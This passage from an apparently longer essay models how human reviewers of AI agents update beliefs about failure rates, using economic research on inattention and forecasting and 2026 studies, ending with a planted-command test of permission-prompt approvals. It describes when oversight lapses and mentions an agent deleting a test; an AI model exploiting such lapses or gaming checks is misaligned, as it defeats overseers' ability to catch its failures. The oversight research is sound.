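A thoughtful reviewer would not stay at 2% forever, though. Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, analyses a person who knows that the world switches between two states and whose belief therefore drifts towards the long-run average between looks. Suppose a reviewer is certain today that the agent fails on 2% of tasks, but knows that suppliers sometimes swap in the model that fails on 8%, and sometimes swap it out again. After t weeks without looking, their probability that the worse model is running is

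π(1 − e^(−st))

where π is the share of time it runs in the long run and s is the combined rate of switching in both directions. With π = 50% and s = 0.1 per week, the expected failure rate passes 3.2% after about five weeks, and the reviewer looks again. With π = 10%, it never rises above 2.6%, and the reviewer never looks again.

That calculation treats each task as if it were the last, but a forward-looking reviewer would also value information for later decisions. In the example, learning that the rate has risen to 8% is worth about 0.026κ per task, net of the extra attention, or 2.6κ over the next hundred tasks. A reviewer with a long queue therefore has good reason to look at work that would not be worth reading for its own sake. But the benefit arises only if the agent has changed. If the chance of that is one in ten, checking is worth about 0.26κ over those hundred tasks, and a reviewer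 will still leave the log closed if opening and understanding it takes more effort than that.

In Barilla's model, the decision-maker is fully forward-looking, and each look has a fixed cost plus a variable cost that depends on how much they learn. In the long run, they either stop looking or look at regular intervals, each time their uncertainty reaches a set level. Someone who starts with vague beliefs may never look, while someone with the same costs but better initial information keeps looking forever. Foresight therefore makes the trap smaller but does not always remove it. In this model, the trapped person is the one who knows little, because a small improvement on vague knowledge does not justify the fixed cost.

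When the world changes faster, there is more to learn, but what a person learns goes out of date sooner, so people do not necessarily look more often. As the fixed cost shrinks towards zero, the best policy is to wait, or to gather just enough information to confirm the current belief, until rare news causes a jump to another belief. To an observer, someone who follows this policy looks much like one of Mankiw and Reis's inattentive people, but may have been paying attention all along.

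### Minutes of checking

Entropy is an awkward unit for anyone with a stopwatch. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search that takes time. If a draft contains a fault, finding it takes T minutes on average, and the chance of having missed it falls exponentially as the search goes on. Repairing a fault that the reviewer finds takes R minutes, and a fault that gets through costs L minutes later. The best checking time for someone who believes that a share p of drafts are faulty is

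T × ln(p/p†), where p† = T/(L − R)

and zero if p is below p†. In Lijo's example, T is 5 minutes, R is 10 and L is 600, so checking stops paying at a fault rate of about 0.85%.

With those values, a reviewer who believes the failure rate is 2% checks each task for 4.3 minutes, and one who believes it is 8% checks for 11.2. If the true rate is 8%, the first reviewer spends about seven minutes less on each task but misses failures in 3.4% of tasks instead of 0.85%. After counting the later losses from those failures, this reviewer is about eight minutes per task worse off. Believing the rate is 8% when it is really 2% loses about three minutes per task, so trusting the agent too much is the worse error. Both reviewers keep finding failures that could correct their beliefs, but a reviewer who comes to believe the rate is below 0.85% stops checking and no longer finds them.

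A reviewer needs about 350 checked drafts without a fault to be 95% confident that the fault rate is below that limit, and a new model makes that record much less informative. The logarithmic rule depends on the exponential search, but for any pattern of search, trusting too much never leads a reviewer to check for longer or let fewer faults through.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer checking figures in financial briefs. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the AI checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The AI also switched between checking everything and checking almost nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change. The experiment provides little evidence about how people would behave.

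### When reviewers forget

All of these models assume that people remember perfectly what they learned earlier. Sung (2025), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, drops that assumption to explain a puzzle in surveys of forecasters. Average forecasts move too little, as the positive regression slope shows, but when individual forecasters revise their forecasts, they typically revise them too far.

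Sung's explanation is that people are imprecise about both new and old information. Noisy attention makes them discount the news, while noisy memory makes them rely less on their previous view, so they revise it further in response to what they do notice. Much of this excess revision differs from person to person and cancels out in the average, which still updates slowly because attention is limited. A reviewer who remembers the agent's record poorly would behave like the one who counted 100 old tasks as only 25 and moved to 6% instead of 4%, so a large revision is weak evidence that someone has looked closely.

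The effect of the news also fades. A reviewer who catches the agent deleting a test in March may think much worse of it that week, then mostly return to their earlier opinion by June, though the agent has not changed. Sung finds this spike and decline mainly in long-range forecasts, which depend more on accumulated knowledge. Short-range forecasts are mostly slow to respond to news.

Estimates of attention also depend on whether the model allows for forgetting. Sung estimated the attention and memory frictions together for eight economic variables, and the attention friction was nearly twice as large as in models that assume perfect memory. In those models, the extra responsiveness that comes from forgetting is counted as closer attention. Researchers who ignored memory when studying overseers could likewise overestimate how carefully the overseers look.

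## Telling rare updates from weak ones

An average belief of 3.8% one week after the model change could mean that seven of the ten reviewers have not looked, or that all ten have looked but changed their beliefs too little.

The two groups need different help. Reviewers who have not looked at the log need a reminder or a rule that gets them to open it. Reviewers who looked but updated too little need clearer evidence, such as a summary that lists deleted tests. Swapping these remedies would achieve very little, because the first group would still not open the log and the second would still be reading a vague one.

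The groups would also behave differently in the meantime. With the losses assumed earlier, a reviewer stops reading finished tasks when they believe the failure rate is below 3.2%. Seven of the ten reviewers in the first group have estimates below that limit and accept everything unread, while most in the second group have estimates above it and keep checking.

### Why averages cannot settle it

Shintani and Ueda (2021), in *Identifying the Source of Information Rigidities in the Expectations Formation Process*, put both kinds of lag into one model. A share 1 − λ of people look in each period. Those who look catch up on everything they have missed, but each period's evidence is noisy and has a gain of G. The average error is then

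[1 − (1 − λ)G] / [(1 − λ)G] × (this period's average revision) − [(1 − G)λ] / [(1 − λ)G] × (last period's average revision) + surprise

The second term disappears if every reviewer looks at the evidence (λ = 0) or if the evidence is exact (G = 1). That leaves the Coibion and Gorodnichenko regression, whose single slope can result from either rare or weak updates.

Averages are more informative when both lags are large. Suppose half of the reviewers look each week and the gain is 0.6. The average again rises to 3.8% in the first week, but reaches 5.4% in the second instead of 5.1%, because those who look then have two weeks of evidence to read. The coefficient on last week's revision is −0.67. In American inflation forecasts, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated this coefficient at −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. As Shintani and Ueda point out, the coefficient is close to zero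 whenever either lag is small, so we can't tell from the estimate which lag was present.

### Disagreement

The amount of disagreement among reviewers better distinguishes rare updates from weak ones. The table compares the spread of beliefs (standard deviation, in percentage points) in two cases. In the first, reviewers update rarely but read the evidence perfectly. In the second, every reviewer checks the evidence weekly, updates with a gain of 0.3, and independently misreads the failure rate by about 2 points.

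| Weeks since the change | Average belief | Spread if updates are rare | Spread if updates are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3.8% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 7.8% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

When updates are rare, a change in the agent divides the group into people who know and people who don't, so the spread jumps and then shrinks as the stragglers catch up. When updates are weak, everyone moves together, and the spread depends only on how badly they misread the evidence. Shintani and Ueda express this as an equation for the variance, which is the square of the spread:

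variance now = λ × (previous variance) + [λ/(1 − λ)] × (average revision)² + a constant due to noise

For the second week of rare updates, it gives 0.7 × 7.56 + 2.33 × 1.26² = 9.0, so the spread is 3.0.

Early tests on forecasters gave conflicting results. Coibion and Gorodnichenko looked for a jump in disagreement among forecasters after specific shocks, such as changes in technology or oil prices, and found almost none, which favoured weak updates. Hur and Kim (2015), in *Information Rigidities in Survey Data*, objected that several shocks can hit at once and offset each other, so a test that isolates one of them overstates how much news there was. They instead measured news by the size of the average forecast revision. Among American professional forecasters between 1969 and 2015, larger revisions came with significantly more disagreement in 21 of 24 combinations of variable and forecast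 horizon. In a second survey, the same held for five of six variables. The exception was consumer prices, which is a problem for their objection because Coibion and Gorodnichenko had studied inflation.

Shintani and Ueda applied their variance equation to American inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2014 and rejected both the model with only rare updates and the model with only weak ones. Disagreement depended on past disagreement and on the size of the revision, which weak updates alone cannot explain, and it had a constant part, which rare updates alone cannot explain. In their best-fitting model, which combined the two, about 57% of forecasters updated in a given quarter, with a gain of between 0.8 and 0.9. On these figures, rare updating was the larger problem, but the gain is imprecise and could have been as low as 0.3 in one version of the model. The model also assumes that forecasters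 learn each quarter's true inflation one quarter later. Overseers seldom learn last week's true failure rate, so noise probably matters more for them.

Disagreement among reviewers doesn't reliably show whether some of them failed to look. If five reviewers have a gain of 0.1 and five have a gain of 0.5, then after one week the first group's estimate is 2.6% and the second's is 5%. The spread has risen although everybody looked. People can also agree without looking, by copying each other. In *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, Fuhrer found that individual forecasters revise towards the median of the previous survey. Reviewers who discuss their agent over lunch might likewise settle on an opinion that only one of them has checked.

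A stricter test considers only people who have just updated. In the pure sticky-information model, they all hold the same, fully informed view, so any disagreement among them is evidence against the model. Andrade and Le Bihan found that forecasters in their European survey who had just revised still disagreed. Other forecasters had not revised at all, which is evidence against the pure noisy-information model. They also built a model with both kinds of lag, but it could not reproduce the size of the forecasters' errors and the size of their disagreement at the same time.

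An unchanged forecast is weaker evidence that the forecaster did not update than it seems, because forecasters usually publish numbers rounded to one decimal place, which can hide small revisions. Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014) report in *Information Rigidities* that, in Andrade and Le Bihan's simulations, this rounding alone would make 10% to 20% of forecasters appear not to have revised, even if all of them updated continuously.

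### An agent with one overseer

Comparing people's views requires several people who watch the same agent, but many agents have only one overseer. The regression of errors on revisions does not work for a single person.

A reviewer who updates rarely but fully makes revisions only in weeks when they look, and their errors in those weeks are unpredictable, so their revisions don't predict their errors. Over a long record in which the agent sometimes improves and sometimes gets worse, the slope is zero whether they look every week or once a year.

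A short record can produce an impossible estimate. Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 8% and the reviewer looks only in the third week. Over five weeks, their revisions are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 0 percentage points, and their errors are 6, 6, 0, 0 and 0. Regressing the errors on the revisions gives a slope β of −0.5. The formula λ = β/(1 + β) then puts the reviewer's probability of not updating at −1.

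A reviewer who looks at noisy evidence every week and weighs it correctly also has a slope of zero in the long run. After a real change, they revise too little, so their error has the same sign as their revision. When they react to a run of bad luck, the error has the opposite sign. With the right gain, the two effects cancel. A nonzero slope therefore indicates that a reviewer uses what they know poorly, as Shintani and Ueda note. It does not show whether their updates are rare or weak.

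The regression needs a group of reviewers. Coworkers who each oversee a separate copy of the same agent might form one, since a supplier's change to the agent would reach all of them at once. Dovern and colleagues use a version of the test that would suit such a group well because it doesn't require the true outcome. They regress each average revision on the previous one. With rare updates, the slope is λ. The ten reviewers' average moved by 1.8 points in the first week and 1.26 in the second, so the slope is 1.26/1.8 = 0.7. This version also needs a group, because successive revisions by one person who updates rarely are unrelated.

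Dovern and colleagues applied it to forecasts of economic growth in 36 countries. The average forecasts gave a λ of about 0.5 per quarter, or six months between updates. Yet 80% to 90% of individual forecasters changed their forecast at least once in any three months, and Dovern and colleagues conclude that rare updating explains little of the delay. Many of the revisions were tiny, though, so the earlier caution about counting revisions applies. Individuals' successive revisions were also related, with a slope of 0.20, compared with 0.40 for the averages. This fits neither pure model, because people who use their information well should not be able to predict their own next revision.

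Economists disagree about what individuals get wrong. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Pedro Bordalo and colleagues regressed errors on revisions for individual professional forecasters and for their average forecast. Individuals mostly revised too far, while the average moved too little. Sung attributes this pattern to imperfect memory, but Bordalo and colleagues argue that people give too much weight to whatever recent news has made more likely.

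Fuhrer reached the opposite conclusion about individuals after examining two surveys of professionals, one American and one European, and a survey of American households with more than 500,000 responses. People in all three tied their new forecast to their own previous one and made too little use of news. Few professionals left their forecast unchanged from one quarter to the next, which contradicts the sticky-information model. Those who revised did so inefficiently, which contradicts the noisy-information model as well. Fuhrer also argues that Bordalo and colleagues' test shows that errors are predictable but is a weak way to tell overreaction from underreaction.

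If researchers still dispute even the direction of individual errors with thousands of forecasts to study, a slope estimated from one overseer's few months of history would be very hard to interpret.

### Whether a belief moves, and how far

A researcher who can ask the same person for their view repeatedly has a more direct method. A double-hurdle model separates whether the person changes their view from how far they change it when they do. *Belief adjustment* (Henckel, Menzies and colleagues, 2021) developed such a model and tested it on 245 students in England.

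A computer secretly chose one of two urns. Urn 1, chosen with a probability of 60%, held seven white balls and three orange ones, and Urn 2 held the reverse. The computer then drew eight balls, returning each one before the next draw. After every draw, the student stated the probability that the balls came from Urn 1, and more accurate answers earned more money. Each student went through this seven times. Every ball carries information, so a Bayesian would move every time. A white ball on the first draw, for instance, raises the probability from 60% to 78%:

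(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.78

Yet the students repeated their previous answer 38% of the time. Rounding to whole percentages would explain only a small part of this. But many students moved in steps of 5 or 10 points, and rounding that coarsely could hide more updates, especially late in a series, when the correct answer is close to 0% or 100%.

The model has two equations:

chance of moving = Φ(d + g × z)

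size of move = b × (Bayesian step since the last move) + error

Here z is the strength of the evidence that has built up against the person's current answer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The constant d is the person's tendency to move regardless of the evidence, and g is how much the evidence matters. The method measures the size of the move on a scale that stretches probabilities near 0% and 100%, and b is 1 for someone who catches up completely. Both d and b vary from person to person, so the method estimates them for each individual, relying partly on the pattern across the group.

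A typical student had a 52% chance of changing their answer when no evidence had built up. The estimates of d (0.061) and g (0.597) imply that this chance rises to about 74% when z is 1 and 90% when z is 2. Students who changed their answer covered 82% of the Bayesian step on average, though about a third of the students went past it. Henckel and colleagues also fitted a model with only the second equation, which counts every unchanged answer as an update of size zero, and the estimated step fell to 52%. A researcher with only that figure would have concluded that students generally made updates that were too small, when many of them were keeping their answer for a while and then covering most of the Bayesian step.

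In another version of the experiment, students could count the 1s in a grid of 0s and 1s. The task was unpaid, and the instructions made clear that it was optional. Even so, the chance of moving fell from about 50% to 40%, and the typical move shrank from about 80% to 56% of the Bayesian step. In a third version, students had to check a sum to find out the colour of the ball. That made them less likely to move but had no clear effect on how far they moved.

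Distraction therefore made updates both less frequent and smaller. An overseer who is busy with other work could have both problems, which complicates the choice of remedy. A quiet half-hour for reviewing might help more than either a reminder or a better log.

### Learning how accurate an AI is

The evidence closest to AI oversight comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. The AI had a fixed accuracy on each kind of task. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. This produced 7,200 judgments.

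Biswas and colleagues compared these with a Bayesian benchmark that works like the pooling of old and new tasks described earlier. It treats the person's starting belief as a record of S imaginary trials:

benchmark = (S × starting belief + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

They estimated S by asking people in advance what they would believe after a single success or a single failure. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. Participants also carried beliefs over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy differed between them. Someone whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. An overseer who moves a trusted agent from routine repairs to unfamiliar work might make the same mistake.

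"Half as far" could mean that everyone moved halfway or that many people did not move. A second paper, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), separates the two. Of the changes in stated belief, 67.3% were zero and 76.4% were smaller than 5 points. The slope of actual changes on Bayesian ones was 0.494 across all trials, but 0.949 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08) among trials where the stated belief moved. That interval includes 1, the slope for a full Bayesian update.

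The visible updating rate is 0.327 per trial. If people had moved on a randomly chosen third of trials and taken 0.949 of the Bayesian step each time, the overall slope would be about 0.327 × 0.949 = 0.31. The actual slope was 0.494, which suggests that people moved more often when the evidence was strong. By a rough calculation, the trials with movement made up a third of the total but contained about half of the evidence, measured by the squared Bayesian step (0.494/0.949 = 0.52).

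A direct test supports this, as people were more likely to change their answer the further the outcome was from what they had expected. For someone who gives the AI an 80% chance of being right, the gap is 0.8 after a failure and 0.2 after a success. By Biswas and colleagues' estimates, that person's odds of changing their answer are about 2.2 times as high after a failure as after a success. This is state-dependent updating, as in Eva and colleagues' household experiment.

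People who never changed their beliefs during a task had as much reason to as everyone else, since outcomes over all 30 trials surprised them just as much. At the start of a task, their beliefs were about 30 points from the AI's true accuracy, similar to other people's. By the end they were no closer, while the others had narrowed the gap to 21 points. Knowledge of AI, general trust in automation and skill at the task did not separately predict who would never change their beliefs during a task, so an employer could not easily use a questionnaire to pick attentive overseers.

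Biswas and colleagues caution that people may leave an answer unchanged even when their view has shifted, because the shift seemed too small to report or because they were tired of moving the slider. Rounding can also make weak updates look like rare ones. Someone whose view rises by 2 points on every trial, but who always answers to the nearest 10, shows no change on four trials out of five and a jump of 10 points on the other. The researchers found nearly the same pattern when they counted only movements of at least 2 or 5 points, but a threshold cannot reveal changes that people never reported.

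The figure of 0.949 is subject to selection because it covers only trials on which people chose to move. It does not predict how far people would have moved on the other trials if prompted to answer afresh.

The third caveat is that ten trials are too few to say with confidence which kind of updater someone is. Biswas and colleagues fitted competing models to each person's ten trials on a task. The "never updates" model fit best most often, in 35.5% of cases, followed by a model with different responses to good and bad news, in 26.1%. The researchers then generated artificial data from each model and checked whether the procedure could identify the model that produced it. It did so 60% of the time for "never updates", 40% for the good-and-bad-news model and as little as 4% for some others.

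Even the updating rate of one in three is probably too high for overseers, because the experimenters showed participants every outcome. Participants who kept their answer had therefore seen the new outcome. If an overseer opened the log on half of the available occasions and updated on a third of those, their updating rate would be one in six. Reminders to open the log could raise it to one in three at most.

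### What kind of evidence moves people

Two other experiments from 2026 examined which evidence people respond to. In Li and Steyvers (2026), *Learning to Trust*, 200 people learned to judge an AI by its stated confidence. On each of 50 trials, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, guessed whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The AI was right half the time, so its confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others. For another group, its confidence was reversed, so it was wrong more often when it stated higher confidence.

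Li and Steyvers estimated separate learning rates for successes and failures. A learning rate, like the gain, determines how strongly one outcome changes a belief. With the overconfident AI, people's general trust responded more to failures (0.46) than to successes (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it responded more to successes (0.51) than to failures (0.14). People reacted most to the outcomes that revealed how the AI's confidence was misleading, whether those were failures or successes.

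In the reversed condition, the average again combined people who learned the pattern with people who didn't, which can look like slow learning by everyone. Accuracy rose from 42% in the first ten trials to 69% in the last ten, but 44% of the participants had not learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. After a wrong answer from the AI, those who learned changed how they read its confidence about 30 times as fast as those who didn't. All of this took place in about nine minutes, with instant feedback.

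*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested whether it helps to tell people how accurate an AI is. Each of 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. After each estimate, they saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was over 21 and could revise their answer. The researchers told half the participants how often the AI was right, both overall (about 76% of the time) and for each age group. They told the other half nothing about its accuracy.

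The information barely changed how people updated. The two groups' final answers were about equally accurate. Those who had received the figure said afterwards that the AI had been right 68% of the time on average, and the others said 67%.

How much people changed their estimates depended on whether the AI contradicted them. People who were already fairly sure that someone was over 21 hardly changed their estimate when the AI agreed. When people had put the chance at 10% or less and the AI said "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they had put it just below 50%, the same answer from the AI raised their average estimate by only 8 points.

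Bayes' theorem implies nearly the reverse. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. If its advice was independent of what the participant had noticed, an answer of "over 21" should have raised a 2.5% belief that the person was over 21 to about 7%, and a 45% belief to about 69%. Some of the large jumps may have been sensible, because participants' first answers fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, so even those who felt certain had good reason to reconsider. The small changes by participants who started near 50% are harder to justify.

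The experiment measured beliefs about faces, not the AI, so its numbers do not apply to reviewers who oversee agents. But it gives reason to doubt that publishing an agent's failure rate would be enough to correct reviewers' views. A reviewer who trusts an agent might learn more from one clear failure of a kind they had thought impossible.

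## What an unchanged approval says about belief

Participants in the laboratory often repeated their previous answer, and some may have changed their minds without reporting it. Research on professional forecasters is a reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) studied about 100 forecasters a year as they predicted American inflation on Bloomberg's terminals, where they can revise at any time and see each other's named forecasts.

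### Learning without revising

Between 2010 and 2019, these forecasters changed their prediction for the year in 43% of months, by a quarter of a percentage point on average. A newly set forecast had a 50% chance of being changed. The chance was below 30% for a forecast that had stood for six months, and 10% after eleven.

The sticky-information model, with its constant chance of updating, cannot produce this decline. A fixed cost of revising would by itself make the chance rise, since belief would drift further from the published number. Baley and Turén get a falling chance by combining such a cost with learning. Each month, their model forecaster updates a private belief by Bayes' theorem, then chooses the published forecast f that minimises the sum over the year of

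(f − x)² + r(f − F)² + m (only if the forecast changes)

Here x is the year's inflation, F is the average forecast, r is how much the forecaster wants to stay near that average, and m is the penalty for revising. As the year goes on, less remains to be learned, so the forecaster's belief changes less and a revision is seldom worth the penalty.

The values that fit best are r = 0.73 and m = 0.06. Ignoring later months, a forecaster would then revise to (belief + 0.73 × expected average forecast)/1.73, but only if that differed from the current forecast by more than about 0.19 points. Barcelona School of Economics' *The Hidden Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* gives two examples for someone whose published forecast is 2% and whose belief is now half a point away from it. If they believe inflation will be 2.5% but expect an average forecast of 1.5%, the formula gives 2.08%, and they leave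 the forecast alone. If they believe 1.5% and expect an average of 2%, it gives 1.71%, and they revise.

The model forecasters revise in 40% of months, close to the 43% for real forecasters. Baley and Turén chose the parameters to match that figure and the falling chance of revision, so the fit shows only that people whose beliefs are up to date could produce such a record. Better evidence comes from forecasters who were also predicting the following year's inflation. With six months of the current year left, those who had just revised their forecast for next year left this year's unchanged 20% of the time, and the share rose as the year ran out. They had presumably learned something, though late in a year some news matters only for the next one.

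Baley and Turén think the forecasters wanted to look steady. They acknowledge that m could also stand for the effort of getting information or logging in, in which case the belief itself might be stale. The motives are also hard to tell apart. In the published estimates, universities care least about staying near the average and financial institutions care most. A February 2024 draft of *Lumpy Forecasts* matched the model to partly different features of the same survey and reversed the ranking.

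Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2018), in *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates*, used the Bloomberg survey for 2007 to 2014 and found no sign of herding. Their model fitted worse when it assumed that forecasters learned from the average forecast. That is evidence against forecasters copying each other for information, but they could still dislike standing out. Like Sheng and Wallen, Giacomini and colleagues accept that forecasters may look at new information and change nothing, so they treat the share who revise as a lower bound on the share who pay attention.

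Reporting frictions also matter to the dispute over whether individuals overreact. Someone who publishes several months of learning at once makes a revision that looks too large for the latest news. When Baley and Turén kept only the months with a revision and removed the estimated influence of the average forecast, the slope of individual errors on revisions shrank from −0.76 to −0.29. Some overreaction remained, but much of the overreaction found in earlier tests may have come from how people report.

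### Approvals and thresholds

Unlike a forecaster, who publishes a number, a reviewer who answers a permission prompt gives only a yes or no. That answer changes only when the reviewer's belief crosses a threshold.

Suppose that approving a bad action does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Once the reviewer has finished reading, they should approve if the chance that the action is bad is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A reviewer whose estimate rises from 1% to 6% expects six times as many bad actions but still approves every action. If their estimate later rises from 9% to 11%, they start rejecting. Someone with only the approval record would date the change of mind to the second rise and miss the first, which was larger.

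Decisions on actions with different stakes would reveal more about a reviewer's belief. If approving a bad action is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold for rejection is a 5% chance that the action is bad. A reviewer who puts the chance at 6% would reject that action but still approve ordinary ones, which have a 10% threshold. Somebody who knew both thresholds could then place the reviewer's belief between 5% and 10%. But the thresholds depend on the consequences for the reviewer, including deadlines and awkward conversations, and outsiders rarely know those.

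*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that a record of accept-or-reject decisions is no evidence that the reviewer could tell good work from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and notes that people may have to rely on a system they distrust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had more confidence in their teachers than in AI, but relied more on AI because it was easy to reach and let them ask questions anonymously.

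Some committees have recorded both their members' opinions and their votes, which offers a rare chance to compare the two. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used transcripts from the committee that sets American interest rates. Between 1989 and 1997, voting members spoke against the chair's proposed rate 11.8% of the time and against his proposed signal about future policy 19.1% of the time. Official votes covered both proposals, and only 7.5% of the votes were dissents. Meade suggests that members dissented only when their disagreement was large enough. The gap was wider at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions.

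### When staying put is correct

Some reviewers keep their view because they have little reason to change it. For example, a reviewer who has seen 2 failures in 200 tasks might believe the failure rate is 1%. One more failure would raise the estimate only to 3/201, or about 1.49%. If asked for a whole percentage, the reviewer could correctly answer "1%" both before and after that failure.

This assumes that the agent is the same as it was 200 tasks ago. On that assumption, the reviewer's estimate would reach 10% only after 20 failures in a row (22/220), and nobody should wait that long if the supplier might have replaced the model. A reviewer who knows of a replacement and gives the old record the weight of only 20 tasks reaches 10% after two failures (2.2/22).

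Discounting older evidence also keeps the gain from shrinking when change is gradual. If a reviewer inspects ten tasks a week and discounts all older evidence by a tenth each week, the gain settles at 10%, compared with 1% after 1,000 tasks without discounting.

The table shows how much one failure should change the reviewer's belief under different assumptions. In the last row, the agent's failure rate is 1% unless the supplier has swapped in a worse model.

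| What the reviewer assumes | Estimate before the failure | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never changes | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| A new model has arrived, and the old record counts for a tenth | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| There is a 5% chance that a model with an 8% failure rate has arrived | 1.4% | 3.1% |

A reviewer whose estimate rises from 1% to 3% has moved about four times as far as they should if the agent never changes, but less than half as far as they should if the agent has a new model. Calling a reviewer rigid therefore makes no sense without saying what they should have believed.

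Whoever sets that benchmark must decide whether it reflects what the reviewer could have known or what was true. In the February draft of *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén simulated a rise in inflation volatility like that of 2008–09 and 2020–21, once with forecasters who knew about it and once with forecasters who didn't. The simulation with uninformed forecasters matched the real survey better, especially the sharp increase in errors. Real forecasters may thus have reasoned correctly from assumptions that suited calmer years. Similarly, a reviewer whose supplier silently replaces a model is not to blame for missing the change, but still supervises the agent just as poorly. A study of oversight should therefore report the lag against both benchmarks.

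People do discount old evidence when a break is obvious. Giacomini and colleagues estimate that forecasters trusted their own models strongly in ordinary years and much less during the 2008–09 crisis. This is slightly at odds with the simulation, though a forecaster can abandon an old model and still underestimate how turbulent conditions have become.

The benchmark also depends on what evidence counts as available. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never completed a full task because the bugs were in code they could not see. Progress resumed once the feedback drew on the code. A reviewer who sees only a clean result may be right to keep their view, even when the code contains good reason to change it.

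How strongly a reviewer seems to react to evidence also depends on how the question is worded. *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating* reports experiments in which people underreacted to signals when inferring an underlying state and overreacted to the same signals when predicting outcomes. A reviewer might therefore seem to underreact when asked whether the supplier has changed the model, and to overreact when asked how many of the next hundred tasks will fail.

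### Four reviewers who approve everything

Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev each oversee an agent that has failed 2 of 200 tasks, and each has a rejection threshold of 10%. All four approved every request last month, but for different reasons.

Ana read the logs of 50 new tasks, found no failures and lowered her estimate from 1% to 0.8%. A count of changed decisions, or of changes in her estimate rounded to whole percentages, would class her as inattentive, even though she is fully up to date. She may still have seen what she expected to see. Kapons and Kelly (2026), in *Biased Inference due to Prior Beliefs*, found that stock analysts and professional forecasters interpret new signals in light of their existing beliefs. Ana could have mistaken the agent's deletion of a test for tidying up. To check, somebody who doesn't know her opinion of the agent would have to read the same logs.

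Ben read about several failures and now puts the chance of a bad action at 15%. He still approves because a senior colleague already has and he doesn't want to overrule them, so his approvals are rigid even though his belief isn't.

The Federal Reserve's records suggest that people like Ben are common. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) coded what each participant wanted at 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. A member who wanted an interest rate a full percentage point further from the committee's position, a very large disagreement, was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent. A member's preferences had almost 20% less influence on the decision for each dissent in the previous four meetings. Howes and colleagues see this as a punishment, but note that members may instead dissent when they can tell they have already lost the argument.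 The chair mattered more than the size of the disagreement, with dissent nearly 12 points more likely under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin. By analogy, Ben's approvals may depend more on who runs his team than on what the agent does.

Carla approves whatever a trusted colleague approves, without reading anything. If her colleague is well informed and tells her what they think, her belief about the agent will be accurate and current, so she will do well on a measure of how far beliefs lag behind the evidence. But her approval adds no check on the agent, because any mistake by her colleague becomes hers too. A team therefore needs to know both its updating rate and how many of its members formed their beliefs independently.

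Dev never reads the log and keeps his estimate at 1%. As long as the agent hasn't changed, his estimate is almost the same as Ana's, and if the stakes are low enough, approving without reading may even be his best policy. But his updating rate is zero, which matters once the log contains something that should change his mind.

Suppose that a clear and serious failure then appears in all four logs, bad enough to push an attentive reviewer above 10%.

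| | Opens the log | Private estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Rises | Rejects |
| Ben | Yes | Rises | Approves while his colleague does |
| Carla | No | Follows her colleague's | Follows her colleague's |
| Dev | No | Stays at 1% | Approves |

Access records distinguish Ana and Ben from Carla and Dev, though opening a log is weak evidence that someone read it properly. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. Ben's private estimate would reveal what he really believes, provided he trusts the researchers to keep it from his colleagues.

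Researchers could identify Carla by hiding her colleague's decision until she has made her own. She would then have to read the log or guess, while Dev, who approves whatever his colleagues do, would approve as usual. The method is familiar from research on AI advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 took people through the decision in steps, typically asking for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

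A question about the agent's failure rate may prompt Dev to open the log, so a researcher who asked for estimates every week could raise the updating rate they were trying to measure.

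## Field tests of people who approve agents' actions

A seeded test avoids this problem because it doesn't ask the reviewer for an estimate. Experimenters place a harmless request that looks dangerous among the ordinary ones and record whether the reviewer refuses it. Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026, and several smaller studies from the same year help explain why reviewers miss such requests.

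### One planted command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

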